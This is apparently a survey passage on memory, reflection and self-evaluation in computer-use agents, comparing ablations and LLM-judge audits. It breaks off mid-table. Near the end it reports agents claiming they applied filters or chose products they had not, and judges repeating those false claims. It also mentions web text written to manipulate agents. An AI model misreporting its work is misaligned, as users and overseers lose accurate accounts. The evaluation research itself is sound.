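If the difference is real, the evaluator may have produced it by identifying the steps that mattered and leaving out the mistakes. But a full trajectory is also much longer, and GPT-4o may have lost track of the current task. The worker might also have copied some of the trajectory's many item numbers, which refer to old screens. A simple program that kept only the list of actions, without the numbers, might have captured much of the benefit without any reflection. The experiment therefore favours summaries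 over raw records for this model, but it does not show that the evaluator's judgement was responsible.

Removing the practice phase hurt performance more than removing either memory. Without practice, the agent began the test with empty memories and solved ten tasks. Part of the benefit of practice may come from the practice tasks that started from the same screens as the test tasks. The published ablations do not include a version that practised only on general tasks, which would have shown how much.

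Without memory updates after the practice phase, the agent completed only two fewer tasks. This comparison most directly tests learning during use, but it provides the weakest evidence. One reason may be that the agent failed most of the tasks it attempted, so it had few successful examples to add.

The agent's errors also suggest a limit on how much the summaries could help. Among the failed tasks in the sample, 53% involved clicking or dragging the wrong item even though the right one was visible and the reasoning was correct. About 35% involved a bad plan, and 80% involved mistakes in carrying out the plan, such as repeating an action that had not worked. Many tasks had more than one kind of error. In one GIMP task, the worker kept clicking the wrong icon, and a note about how to make an image background transparent would not help much with that.

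### Agent S2 kept the memory but did not test it

Agent S2, released in 2025, kept its predecessor's knowledge base. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed 27.0% of OSWorld tasks within 15 steps and 34.5% within 50. Much of the improvement came with the stronger model. When Agashe and colleagues ran Agent S2 with GPT-4o, it completed 21.12% within 15 steps, only half a percentage point more than the original Agent S with the same model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Agent S2, which worked only from screenshots, while Agent S also had a list of the items on the screen.

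The Agent S2 ablations, also run on 65 tasks, tested other parts of the system. With separate tools for locating buttons, passages of text and spreadsheet cells, the agent solved 20 tasks within 15 steps and 25 within 50. Without this combination of tools, it solved 18 and 22. When the manager revised the plan after every subtask, and not only after a failure, the agent solved three more tasks within 15 steps and four more within 50. Every version kept the knowledge base, so these results add no evidence about stored summaries.

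An early result suggests that the manager was not always necessary. Agashe and colleagues used only the worker on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 smartphone tasks, because the tasks were shorter. The worker completed 54.3% of them, more than the best earlier system they compared it with.

### Agent S3 removes the manager

The next version went further and removed the manager on desktop tasks as well. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, compared three systems on 361 OSWorld tasks, all with GPT-5 and a limit of 100 steps. (They left out eight tasks that need Google Drive accounts.)

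| System | Success rate | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 73.6 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without the hierarchy | 57.9% | 41.4 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35.1 | 15 minutes |

Without the manager, the agent completed about 33 more tasks and made 43.8% fewer model calls. This is much stronger evidence than the Agent S ablations provide. The p-value is about 0.014 even if the two results are treated as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, which usually makes a difference harder to detect.

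Agent S3 also has no manager, but it adds a coding agent, which can write and run short programs. For example, the coding agent can change 500 cells in a spreadsheet by editing the file directly instead of making hundreds of clicks. The coding agent and any other changes account for the remaining 4.7 percentage points.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the manager. First, current models interpret graphical interfaces well and can maintain a short plan as they work, so they need a separate planner less. Second, subgoals can become stale. If a manager tells a worker to download the attachment from the top message in the inbox and a new message arrives first, the instruction points to the wrong message. Agent S2's manager revised its plan between subtasks, but a flat agent, which has a single level, can do so at any step.

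This is the opposite of the finding for the original Agent S, which completed four more of 65 tasks with its manager than without it. Both results could be right, since GPT-4o may have needed help that GPT-5 does not. But a difference of four tasks is small and may be due to chance, since its p-value is at least 0.125.

### What the flat agent implies for reflections

The comparison with the flat agent changes who makes the plan, but it does not test whether notes on earlier tasks help. The flat agent's success is therefore not evidence against textual rewards, even though the original Agent S introduced hierarchy and stored summaries together.

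It is also unclear whether the Agent S2 runs with GPT-5 used any stored summaries, because the description of the comparison does not mention the knowledge base. If both versions used it, the flat agent did better even without the manager, the component that had read narrative memory. If neither did, the result has no bearing on memory. If only the version with the manager used it, part of the improvement could have come from removing misleading notes.

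The case of Agent S3 is clearer, since Commonplace found no lasting store in it. Simular gave up that store and the manager but kept the reflections, and Agent S3 still makes heavy use of written feedback within a task. The worker reads comments as it goes, and the coding agent writes a summary of what it did and a checklist for the worker, with steps such as opening a report and verifying that it has 12 new rows. The same paper also uses written accounts of several complete attempts to choose the best one, as a later section discusses.

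Removing the manager makes the original form of episodic memory hard to use, because that memory depended on subtasks. A flat agent has no list of subtasks, so there is no obvious point at which to write or retrieve a memory. It could still store summaries of whole tasks. It could also divide a trajectory into parts afterwards, but its designers would need a new way to decide where each part ends.

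The direct test would run a current model in four versions, with and without a manager and with and without stored summaries. The closest published figures are for the original Agent S. They were measured with GPT-4o and combine the summaries with web searches.

### OSWorld scores in late 2026

Recent systems score far above Agent S's 20.58%, but the scores are not strictly comparable because XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems with the benchmark for the 2025 version, OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's copy of the official results, last updated on August 7, 2026, lists Agent S3 with GPT-5 at 62.6%. Picking the best of ten attempts by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 raises this to 72.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single attempt, without an agent framework or a coding tool. In October, Steel.dev, which tracks reported scores, listed Qwen3.8 Max at 86.1%.

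An agent from the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed tops the official list with 90.2%. It scored 325.59 points on 361 tasks, so the figure includes partial credit. The company's announcement (Intelligence Indeed, 2026) attributes much of the result to the software around the model, which it describes in general terms as splitting up tasks, calling tools and recovering from errors. This suggests that some division of labour can still be useful, though not necessarily between a manager and workers. The announcement doesn't mention a memory that lasts from one task to the next.

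It is hard to tell how many leading systems have such a memory. The official table records whether an agent used an accessibility tree, wrote code or made several attempts, but not whether it stored experience. The repository for Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, which scored 74.5%, is called "muscle-mem-agent", but the name is little evidence of how the agent works. *OS-Symphony*, by Yang, Jin and colleagues, describes an agent that scored 65.8% and has a memory component. This component records milestones so that the agent can correct itself during the current task, which makes it closer to Agent S's trajectory reflector than to its episodic memory.

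Past experience contributes to the current scores largely through training. When XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in 2025, it attributed the leading models' success mainly to large collections of human trajectories. In the notation of the first section, that experience went into the parameters $\theta$, whereas Agent S would have put it into the retrieved text $m_t$.

A model can evidently do very well on OSWorld without Agent S's kind of memory. OSWorld is no longer a good test of whether such a memory would raise the score further, because a model that scores 86% has only about 50 tasks left to gain. The benchmark also seldom repeats a task, so old notes have few chances to help. They might help more in an office, where an agent could prepare the same report every Friday.

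*OSWorld 2.0* leaves more room for improvement. GPT-5.5 led Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on September 3, with a partial score of 46.7%, which is the average share of checkpoints passed. The share of tasks completed in full is a stricter measure. The official list had not changed since June, so newer models may already do better. Each task is long enough to contain many subtasks, so an agent with a memory could write and reuse notes even within a single task.

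## Trials of other agents that reflect at two levels

The Agent S ablations left the value of its summaries uncertain. Other researchers have built agents that also keep separate notes on planning and acting. In some trials the agents read their notes before retrying the same tasks, and in others they read them for tasks they have never seen. New tasks are the harder test, because a note about a repeated task can contain part of the answer, such as where a lamp is.

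### Another attempt at the same tasks

Reflexion writes one reflection on a whole failed attempt. *Retrieval-Augmented Hierarchical in-Context Reinforcement Learning and Hindsight Modular Reflections for Task Planning* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAHL, which divides the job between two levels. A manager proposes one goal at a time, and a worker acts until a "finisher" judges the goal complete. The finisher is the model with another prompt, and it is given only the actions since the last completed goal.

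After a failed trial in RAHL, the model sums up what went wrong in one or two sentences. Each of the worker's reflections covers the actions taken towards one goal, and the manager's reflection covers the sequence of goals. The worker has to pursue even a bad goal, which makes it easier to tell a bad plan from bad execution. RAHL stores each reflection under the description of its task or subtask, and later uses embeddings to retrieve the two closest matches from that level's memory.

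Sun and colleagues compared RAHL with Reflexion over five episodes, with GPT-3.5 in both agents:

| Benchmark | RAHL, episodes 1 and 5 | Gain in points | Reflexion, episodes 1 and 5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 67%, 87% | 20 | 54%, 78% | 24 |
| WebShop | 69%, 83% | 14 | 19%, 28% | 9 |
| HotpotQA | 37%, 57% | 20 | 35%, 47% | 12 |

The agents have no reflections during the first episode, so reflection cannot explain any difference between them at that stage. On WebShop, RAHL led by 50 points at the start and 55 at the end. On ALFWorld, Reflexion improved more than RAHL, narrowing the gap from 13 points to 9. HotpotQA was the only benchmark where most of RAHL's lead appeared after the agents had begun to reflect.

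Comparing the gains is a little unfair to RAHL, which had fewer failures left to correct. As a share of first-episode failures, its improvement was larger than Reflexion's on all three benchmarks: 61% against 52% on ALFWorld, 45% against 11% on WebShop, and 32% against 18% on HotpotQA. But this could also mean that a hierarchical agent improves more when it retries a task, whatever its notes contain.

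An ablation by Sun and colleagues tests the reflections more directly. They ran the first episode once and continued from it with different texts in memory. Separate reflections for each level worked better than one reflection on the full trajectory, especially on ALFWorld and HotpotQA. Both worked better than the raw failed trajectories, which soon became too long for the model. The ablation did not include a version that retried with none of these texts in memory.

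The agent did better when GPT-4 wrote the reflections and GPT-3.5 acted on them than when GPT-3.5 did both. On HotpotQA, this pair also did better than GPT-4 alone.

RAHL learns only from failures. In *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) had their agent, Sweet&Sour, reflect on successes too. Sweet&Sour has no separate manager, but it reflects on two scales, after each completed subgoal and after each failed attempt. They tested it mainly on ScienceWorld, a text game with 30 types of science task, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. The game awards points for each completed part of a task, so the agent does not have to judge whether it has completed a subgoal.

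In one task, the agent has to find an animal. If it picks up a dove's egg and earns points, it notes that an egg counts as an animal. If it picks up an axe and fails, it notes that an egg might have been a better choice. The points confirm the first note, but the second is partly a guess.

A note about a completed subgoal goes into short-term memory, where the agent can use it at the next step. The paper is inconsistent about what happens to the note later. According to the main text, all such notes move to long-term memory when an attempt ends, but in the published algorithm they move only if the whole task succeeded. Under the algorithm's rule, an attempt that completed most of its subgoals and then failed would leave only a note about the failure.

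The table gives average ScienceWorld scores out of 100. ReAct, the baseline, writes down its reasoning between actions but carries nothing over from one attempt to the next.

| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | Sweet&Sour, failures only | Sweet&Sour, successes only | Full Sweet&Sour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 21.7 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 32.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24.8 | 27.6 | 31.1 | 32.4 | 44.6 |
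| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 45.3 | 44.9 | 42.3 | 54.6 |

Lippmann and colleagues conclude that reflections on success alone are less effective than reflections on failure alone. Their figures support this only for GPT-4o, and the difference is small for every model. Combining the two kinds raised scores by 7 to 12 points over either kind alone. Part of that advantage comes from timing. Scores fell by 4 to 6 points when one simple long-term memory replaced the two stores.

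Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o, Sweet&Sour scored 54.8 to Reflexion's 22.7 on one genetics task, but 62 to Reflexion's 100 on a friction experiment.

### Notes for tasks the agent has not seen

*H²R* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) argues for storing planning and execution separately. Its example is an agent that has learned to clean a pan and place it on the countertop, and now has to cool some lettuce and place it there too. If the agent stored the first task as a single unit, it will retrieve advice about cleaning pans along with the useful part about the countertop.

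H²R first collects attempts at training tasks without setting any subgoals, because an inexperienced manager might choose bad ones. After a failure, it uses Reflexion to try again, which can produce a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. A model then reads each trajectory and works out which subgoals the agent achieved. For the pan, these might be finding it, cleaning it and placing it.

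Next, the model compares the successful attempt with the failed one and updates a list of general insights about planning. It has four operations:

- **Add** puts a new insight on the list.
- **Modify** rewrites an existing one.
- **Upvote** raises an insight's importance.
- **Downvote** lowers it.

If a successful attempt opened the fridge before trying to cool something and the failed attempt did not, the model could add an insight about this and upvote it when a later pair showed the same pattern. The model also splits the successful trajectory by subgoal and similarly updates a separate list of insights about execution. The votes record how well an idea has held up over several episodes, and Agent S's summaries have no such record.

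Each entry in the planning memory is keyed by a task description and contains the sequence of subgoals and the relevant planning insights. Each entry in the execution memory is keyed by a subgoal and contains the actions that achieved it and the relevant execution insights. The agent searches each memory separately, so for the lettuce task it can retrieve the placing step without the pan.

Ye, Yu and colleagues tested H²R, which reflects at two levels, on ALFWorld and on PDDLGame, a set of planning puzzles. All the agents used Qwen3-235B. On ALFWorld, ReAct, which has no memory, solved 46.3% of tasks, and H²R solved 75.9%. The earlier ExpeL, which extracts insights from successes and failures but does not divide them by level, solved 72.4%, so it achieved most of H²R's improvement over ReAct without the two levels.

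On PDDLGame, ReAct scored 66.7%, ExpeL 72.2% and H²R 80.5%. These percentages match 24, 26 and 29 successes in 36 attempts, so the apparent advantage of dividing the memory may be a difference of three successes.

In the PDDLGame ablation, H²R solved 52.8% of tasks without its planning memory and 61.1% without its execution memory. Ye, Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that both memories are essential. But both scores are lower than that of ReAct, which has no memory. Either memory alone may mislead the agent, or the hierarchy itself may hurt performance until both memories together make up for it. The published results do not include a hierarchical version with neither memory, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

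*LEGOMem* (Han, Couturier and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of a design close to Agent S's. The manager receives memories of whole tasks. Each worker handles one program, such as Excel or email, and receives memories of subtasks. A model writes the memories from successful attempts only. The system retrieves them by task description, or by subtask description in versions that search separately for each subtask.

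From 148 training tasks in OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work, the system obtained 93 memories of whole tasks and 250 of subtasks. Han and colleagues then tested it on 152 other tasks, three times each. The table shows the basic version:

| Who has memories | GPT-4o throughout | GPT-4o manager, GPT-4o mini workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.8% | 35.3% |
| Workers only | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Manager only | 53.3% | 47.6% |
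| Both | 58.4% | 48.0% |

The manager's memory helped more than the workers' memory, and the weaker workers gained nothing from theirs alone. They did better, at 40.4%, when the system searched for suitable memories each time it assigned a subtask. In the Agent S ablations, the workers' memory had helped more, but only by about two tasks.

Han and colleagues also tested adding short passages of reasoning to the memories. With GPT-4o throughout, this raised the basic version's score from 56.4% to 58.4%, but with the weaker workers it lowered the score from 49.8% to 48.0%. Across all versions, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 5.0. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the record of what to do rather than the explanation of why it worked.

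Another way to make notes reusable is to describe subtasks in general terms. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, have a model divide each trajectory into parts, such as logging in or retrieving a list, and write two to four tips for each part. A tip about logging in to Spotify can then help an agent log in to a payment app. The system also writes tips about whole tasks. Its tips come from clean successes, errors the agent recovered from, and successes that took too many steps. For example, an agent that emptied a shopping cart one item at a time gets a tip about the command that empties it at once.

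The system groups tips on similar subtasks and has a model merge them. If two tips conflict, it prefers the one from a successful attempt. Fang and colleagues report gains of up to 14.3 percentage points on new tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps. On complex tasks the gain was 28.5 points, which would be a rise from about 19% to 48%. These are the best results from several configurations, so a typical gain would be smaller.

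### Stored actions instead of reflections

*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate records for subgoals but does not write reflections on them. An agent that finds its task too complex splits it into subgoals and creates another agent for each. These agents can split their subgoals further, which produces a tree. The agent that splits a task also specifies whether the subgoals form a sequence, are independent, or are alternatives to try until one works.

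ReAcTree's memory stores every observation and action of each agent in the tree, with the subgoal as the key. The agents retrieve the closest records as examples, up to 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words). The memory keeps only records from tasks that eventually succeeded, including records of subgoals that failed during those tasks.

This rule can make sense. If the task is to put wine on the coffee table and the wine is in the bedroom, an agent that searches the kitchen should fail to find it. A later agent can still learn from its record how to search a room and when to give up. But the rule can also preserve clumsy behaviour that another agent happened to make up for.

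Choi and colleagues tested ReAcTree on 100 simulated household tasks. Using the model Qwen 2.5 72B, it completed 31 tasks without any memory and 48 with the subgoal records. Adding a separate memory that tracked where objects were during the current task raised the total to 61. ReAct completed 31 tasks with both kinds of memory.

When Choi and colleagues removed the subgoal records, they put an example from a randomly chosen training task in the prompt instead. The test therefore compares relevant examples with a mostly irrelevant one, a control that the Agent S ablations lacked. The control is imperfect because the retrieved examples could also outnumber the single random one.

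The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B completed two tasks without memory, 18 with the subgoal records and 37 with both memories. Most of those records came from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the small model was partly copying a stronger one. Without memory, the small model completed fewer tasks in the tree than as a simple ReAct agent (two against seven), while the 72B model completed more (31 against 13).

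### Deciding which level to blame

A worker can fail at a good plan by clicking the wrong button, or succeed by ignoring a bad plan, so if the agent writes a planning note after every success or failure, some notes will teach the wrong lesson. *CHIME* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough two-level trial so far, tries to solve this problem by assigning credit or blame before writing anything.

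When a task ends, the environment reports whether the agent succeeded. A model then reads the plan, the trajectory and the notes the agent had retrieved. It attributes the result to the plan, the execution, both or neither, and gives its confidence. It then writes a new note only for the level or levels responsible. If a website was down, for instance, the answer should be "neither" and the memories stay unchanged.

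The model also marks any retrieved notes that misled the agent. CHIME uses this to give each note a value $v$ between −1 and 1. A note gains value when the task succeeds and its level gets the credit, and loses value when the model marks it as misleading. For a new task, the system takes the 20 notes with the most similar keys and ranks them by

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \left[1 + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{n}{n+3}\,v,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)\right]$$

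where $n$ is the number of times the agent has used the note. The clip function limits the adjustment to 20% in either direction. The agent reads the top three notes.

In the earlier spreadsheet example, the misleading SUM note scored 0.91 and the correct SUBTOTAL note scored 0.78. In CHIME, if the model marked the SUM note as misleading with full confidence after its first use, $v$ would become −1 and the note's score would fall to 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.73, below that of the SUBTOTAL note. After three such verdicts, the system would delete the SUM note. These corrections depend on someone or something noticing that the total was wrong.

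Ye, Lan and colleagues tested CHIME on four benchmarks covering customer service, everyday services, web research in Chinese and the use of software functions. The agent built its memory on 70% of the tasks, then used it unchanged on the rest. With Qwen3.5-Flash, it completed an average of 34.9% of the new tasks, compared with 31.7% with both memories removed.

Other versions did little better than having no memory, or worse:

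| Version of CHIME | Average on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 34.9% |
| Notes written without assigning credit | 32.4% |
| No memory | 31.7% |
| No planning memory | 31.6% |
| One shared memory for both levels | 31.3% |
| No execution memory | 30.1% |

The lowest figure comes almost entirely from the web research benchmark, where the agent scored 9.2% without execution memory, compared with 19.8% with no memory. On the other three benchmarks, removing planning memory lowered scores more than removing execution memory did, which agrees with the LEGOMem results. As in H²R, an agent with only one of its two kinds of memory could do worse than an agent with neither.

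Ye, Lan and colleagues checked the attributions by repeating them, and the labels agreed in 88% to 98% of cases. This shows that the model is consistent but doesn't establish that its labels are correct. Using a stronger model to make the attributions raised the scores by 2 to 3 points on three benchmarks, so the original attributions could evidently have been better.

### What the designs keep and whose verdict they trust

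| System | What it stores | From which attempts | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S | Summaries | Subtasks marked DONE for the worker, all tasks for the manager | The agent's own models |
| RAHL | Short reflections | Failures | The finisher for each goal |
| Sweet&Sour | Reflections | Completed subgoals and failed attempts | The environment |
| H²R | Insights, with actions for the worker | Successes compared with failures | The environment, for the whole task |
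| LEGOMem | Condensed plans and actions | Successes | The benchmark's check of the whole task |
| Fang and colleagues' system | Tips | Successes, recoveries and failures | Outcome labels, or the model if there are none |
| ReAcTree | Full records of subgoals | Tasks that finally succeeded | The simulator, for the whole task |
| CHIME | Notes with a value attached | Successes and failures | The environment, then a model that assigns credit |

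Only Sweet&Sour receives an independent evaluation of each subgoal. LEGOMem and ReAcTree treat the parts of a successful task as worth keeping, which brings back the credit assignment problem of numerical rewards.

In most of these trials, an environment or a benchmark script reported the final result, but an ordinary user's agent would often have no such report. None of the trials replaced that report with the agent's own judgment while keeping the rest of the system the same, so they do not show how much performance would drop without it.

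Sweet&Sour did best when it learned from both successes and failures, but LEGOMem improved by 12.6 points with GPT-4o from successes alone. Failures may be more useful when the agent faces the same task again, since a warning about a particular mistake applies directly. For a new task, an example of a method that worked may be easier to adapt. This explanation would fit both results, but no trial has tested it directly.

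### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The ALFWorld scores of these systems are not directly comparable, because the systems used different models and were tested under different conditions. Sweet&Sour scored 97% with GPT-4o, RAHL 87% with GPT-3.5, and H²R 76% with Qwen3-235B. RAHL also had five episodes in which to improve, whereas H²R faced new tasks and had at most 30 steps for each.

Reflexion's success rate depends heavily on the base model. In Lippmann and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, it solved 13% of the tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, 61% with Mistral Large 2 and 91% with GPT-4o. This range is far wider than the differences between the methods.

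Comparing each system's improvement over its own baseline only partly solves the problem. On the same benchmark, Sweet&Sour improved on ReAct by 12 points with Llama, 37 with Mistral and 20 with GPT-4o. The weakest model may have been unable to follow good advice, while the strongest had fewer failures left to correct.

The improvement can disappear with a newer model. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) tests ReasoningBank, a system that draws general strategies from attempts the agent itself has judged. With GPT-6 Luna, agents that used ReasoningBank did worse on both ALFWorld and WebShop than agents with no memory.

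Notes can also suit one model better than another. On the customer service benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 30.0% without memory and 36.3% with notes it had written itself under CHIME. With notes written by Qwen3.5-Flash, it scored only 30.8%.

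## How often the evaluator's verdict and summary are wrong

An agent working without a benchmark usually has to judge for itself whether it succeeded. It also stores a summary of what the worker did, and either the judgment or the summary can be wrong.

In the earlier spreadsheet example, the total included hidden rows, so an evaluator that accepted it would give a wrong verdict. In other cases, the total is right but the summary is wrong. The evaluator might credit the result to a number format change that had no effect, omit the condition that no filter was on, or mention a step the worker never took. A script that checks the total would catch the wrong verdict but none of these errors in the summary.

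Researchers have studied errors in the evaluator's verdicts far more often than errors in its summaries. A person can check a verdict with a yes or no, but to check a summary they have to compare every claim in it with the trajectory.

### Tests that passed wrong programs

An early measurement comes from Reflexion's programming experiments, in which a program that passed all of the model's own tests became the final answer. Shinn and colleagues report that 1.4% of the passing programs were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, both in Python. They call this the false positive rate, although the term usually means the share of wrong programs that pass. They also report the opposite error, correct programs that failed the tests.

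| Benchmark | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy with Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed | Right, among programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

Wrong programs that passed the tests can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on MBPP in Python, because they made up about the same share of accepted programs in Rust, where accuracy rose. The model's initial accuracy probably matters too. If 84% of accepted programs are right, the tests can help a model that gets 71% right at the first attempt, but they can't help much if it already gets 80% right. Also, 59% of the Python programs that failed the tests were right, so the model was often trying to repair code that already worked. Shinn and colleagues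 consider this the lesser problem, since the model may recognise a faulty test and keep its program, but the model may also break the program while trying to fix it.

### Correcting answers without outside feedback

Reflexion could run its tests on a computer, but a model that has only its own opinion of its answer is a harder case. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Stechly et al. (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, report that performance collapsed when models criticised their own answers to reasoning and planning problems, but improved greatly with a reliable external check. Simply asking the model again after each failed check kept most of that improvement, so the verdict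 seems to have mattered more than the criticism.

Later results are more favourable to self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found gains both with and without outside information, though they were more stable with it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. The table shows how many wrong answers three of the models corrected and how many correct answers they made wrong, as percentages of all questions. The logic puzzles ask for true and false values that satisfy a formula, and a solution is hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge.

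| Model | Logic puzzles, fixed / broken | BBEH multiple choice, fixed / broken | Humanity's Last Exam, fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro in the first two columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last.)

On the logic puzzles, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 11% of the questions right at first, then changed about three quarters of those answers to wrong ones. Many of them were probably lucky guesses, which a second attempt would easily get wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got 84% of the BBEH questions right at first and changed only one right answer in 29 to a wrong one.

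The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Whether a model can correct itself depends on the model and on how easily it can check the answer. Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the kinds of task that model graders rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Desktop tasks also vary in how easy they are to verify. An agent can check that a file has the right name more easily than it can tell whether a photo looks better than before.

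### Audits of verdicts on trajectories

An evaluator that reads a trajectory has more evidence than a model rereading its own answer, because the trajectory records how the environment responded. Researchers test how well evaluators use this evidence by comparing their verdicts with those of human experts. Two common measures are precision, the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful trajectories that the evaluator accepted.

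*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents and had experts label each one. It tested 12 model judges, and none reached a precision of 70%. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own scripts had a higher precision (83.8%) but a recall of only 55.9%. For example, when a task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, the script rejected a correct answer because the agent gave it in a full sentence instead of giving only the park's name.

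Newer judges are often stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the same trajectories. Judges that write out their verdicts had a precision of 77% to 89%, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. A small model built to make decisions recognised 88.0% of the successes, but its precision was only 65.3%. All the judges were good at noticing when an agent kept repeating itself but poor at noticing harmful side effects.

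Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that judges were between 76% and 91% accurate on 931 phone-agent trajectories. Here, too, the direction of the errors depended on the model. They examined the cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 cases were successes that the judges had rejected, often because they relied too much on the last screenshot and missed evidence in earlier ones. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 cases were failures that the judges had accepted. Some of these attempts were incomplete, and others ignored a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park.

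A stronger model can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager benchmark's judge. On 140 trajectories, the share of failures the judge accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

They did better by changing what the judge does. Their Universal Verifier first writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the attempt both with and without this evidence, since a difference may show that the agent claimed something the screen does not show. On the 140 trajectories, the verifier accepted only 1% of failures, but the researchers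 had used that set while developing it. On a second set of 106, which is a better guide, it accepted 8% of failures. It rejected nearly a third of the successes in both sets.

Clear criteria also helped in *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents in which the judge scores each attempt against a list of requirements. The judge agreed with human annotators on whether the agent succeeded in 97 of 100 sampled attempts. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses a model to filter trajectories for training, and humans agreed with the filter on 87 of 100 trajectories.

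These figures depend on human labels, which also contain errors. In a check by Lù and colleagues, two experts agreed on 89.3% of trajectories. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench lists as successes and considered eight to be failures. In Rosset and colleagues' own study, human annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the verifier's explanation, nearly always from success to failure. The annotators may have noticed errors they had missed earlier or deferred to a confident explanation.

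The audits mostly test models from 2024 and 2025. The best current models may judge more accurately, but agents built on them also attempt much longer tasks, which give a judge more chances to miss something.

### How a false claim gets into a summary

The errors that Lù and colleagues examined in detail also show how wrong descriptions arise. In one case, a user asked an agent to filter a list by a certain ID. The agent tried several times, failed, and then wrote that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated this in its reasoning and accepted the attempt. In another, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent wrote that this was the right product, and the judge, which had no screenshots, accepted this claim.

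An evaluator that relies mostly on the worker's notes, as Agent S's does, could have stored these claims as experience. A judge may also introduce a false claim itself. When a user asked an agent to buy a particular cereal, the agent put the right box in the cart but did not pay. The agent said only that it had found the product, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

Judges can also miss a faulty step because they aren't shown it or aren't told to check it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer support desk in which the correct actions are known exactly, and inserted single faults into correct runs. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the correct runs just as often, because the text it saw was identical. When the judge saw every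 step and was told to check each one, it flagged all the faulty runs and none of the correct ones. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, the difference between the flag rates for faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

A summary of a successful task needs the more thorough check, because a good result is weak evidence that each step was correct. Web pages can also contain text written to manipulate agents. If the evaluator copies that text into a summary, the text can influence tasks long after the agent has left the page.

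### The Behavior Judge and its narratives

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega et al.), a later paper from the Agent S team, introduces a more careful way to describe what an agent did. Agent S3 attempts the same task several times, and another model turns each trajectory into a "behavior narrative", a list of short facts about what each action changed. A component called the Behavior Judge then picks the best attempt using these narratives instead of the agent's own account.

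For every action, this model receives the action and screenshots from before and after it. If the action involved the mouse pointer, the system marks the pointer's position on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged view of the area around it from the second. The system waits three seconds before taking the second screenshot so that slow pages can load. The Behavior Judge reads the resulting facts together with the first and last screenshots of each attempt.

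They compared this with simpler ways of presenting the trajectories. In each case, the judge chose between ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini at each of 361 OSWorld tasks:

| What the judge reads | Success rate of the chosen attempts |
|---|---|
| A summary of the trajectory in three to six sentences | 55.0% |
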